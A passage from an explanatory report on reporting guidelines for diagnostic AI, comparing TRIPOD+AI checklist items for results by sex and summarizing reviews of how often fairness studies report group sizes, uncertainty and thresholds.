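| Patient characteristics in training and test data | 20b, 20c | 25 |
| Threshold and the reason for it | 15, only when developing a model | 15c |
| Four counts | No item | 30, but not by group |
| Performance with confidence intervals | 23a, including key subgroups | 31, but not by group |
| Gap between groups, with its own interval | No item | No item |
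| Calibration by group | 23a, if calibration is one of the measures | No item |
| Missing data | 11, 20b | 20, for test results and diagnoses only |
| Planned or exploratory comparisons | 18c (study protocol) | 21 |

A researcher could follow either guideline fully without publishing a confidence interval for the gap between women and men. The best solution is to use both checklists and also report the gap with its confidence interval. An abstract can also leave out the result for women and still follow the TRIPOD+AI checklist for abstracts, which includes performance with confidence intervals but does not mention subgroups.

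Neither guideline sets a standard of performance, so a study can satisfy every item even if its classifier misses 30% of ill women. For judging whether a study was sound, Collins and colleagues refer readers to a separate tool, PROBAST+AI, published in 2025. Its questions about an evaluation include whether researchers assessed the outcome similarly for everyone and avoided leakage between training and test data. The liver and heart disease studies with synthetic patients would probably do badly on the question about leakage.

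Compliance with TRIPOD+AI depends on who enforces it. Collins and colleagues want journals to require a completed checklist and funders to ask for a reporting plan. They also propose that regulators' reviewers use TRIPOD+AI to check submissions for medical software. These proposals do not by themselves bind any journal or manufacturer. TRIPOD+AI is mainly for models that do not generate text. Its developers did not consider large language models, though they think many of the principles apply to them.

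### How often studies give these details

Straw and colleagues reviewed 60 papers on heart failure classifiers and found that only three mentioned sex differences in performance.

Alluhaibi's review, published in October 2026, searched for publications about bias, fairness or disparity in diagnostic AI, which were more likely to include such results. It excluded 92 (37%) of the 250 articles read in full because they did not give results by any demographic or similar characteristic. The review kept 87 publications and recorded which details each one gave.

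| Detail | Share of 87 publications |
|---|---|
| Number of people in each group | 83% |
| Confirmation that no patient was in both training and test data | 47% |
| Uncertainty of each group's results | 44% |
| Threshold and how the researchers chose it | 36% |
| Source of the demographic information | 30% |
| Results for combinations, such as sex and race | 22% |
| Monitoring of fairness over time or after the model was in use | 8% |

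More than half of these publications gave results for groups without showing the uncertainty in those results. The percentages understate good practice in original studies, because the 87 publications include reviews and tutorials, which may have no threshold or test set to describe. A second count avoids most of this problem because it covers 46 publications with figures detailed enough to extract, 41 of them original or related studies. Only 12 of the 46 gave group sizes, uncertainty and, where relevant, a threshold.

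The review covers all demographic groups, so it does not show how many studies report results for women and men. It also selected publications about bias, and ordinary papers on clinical AI probably do worse. One person extracted all the data, although a second assessor checked the reporting scores.

Besides incomplete reporting, differences in what studies measured made their results hard to combine. Alluhaibi examined five studies of bias in medical imaging that seemed similar enough to pool. One used the false positive rate for the label "no finding", another used the gap in sensitivity, and a third used accuracy on test data with deliberately added bias. If researchers published the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for each group, a reviewer could at least calculate the same error rate for every study of the same disease.

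*Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) should make progress in reporting easier to measure, because it provides a scoring tool for comparing how fully different fields report their prediction models. A survey using the tool could score item 23a separately for sex, since a paper with results only by age or race would otherwise count as complete on that item.
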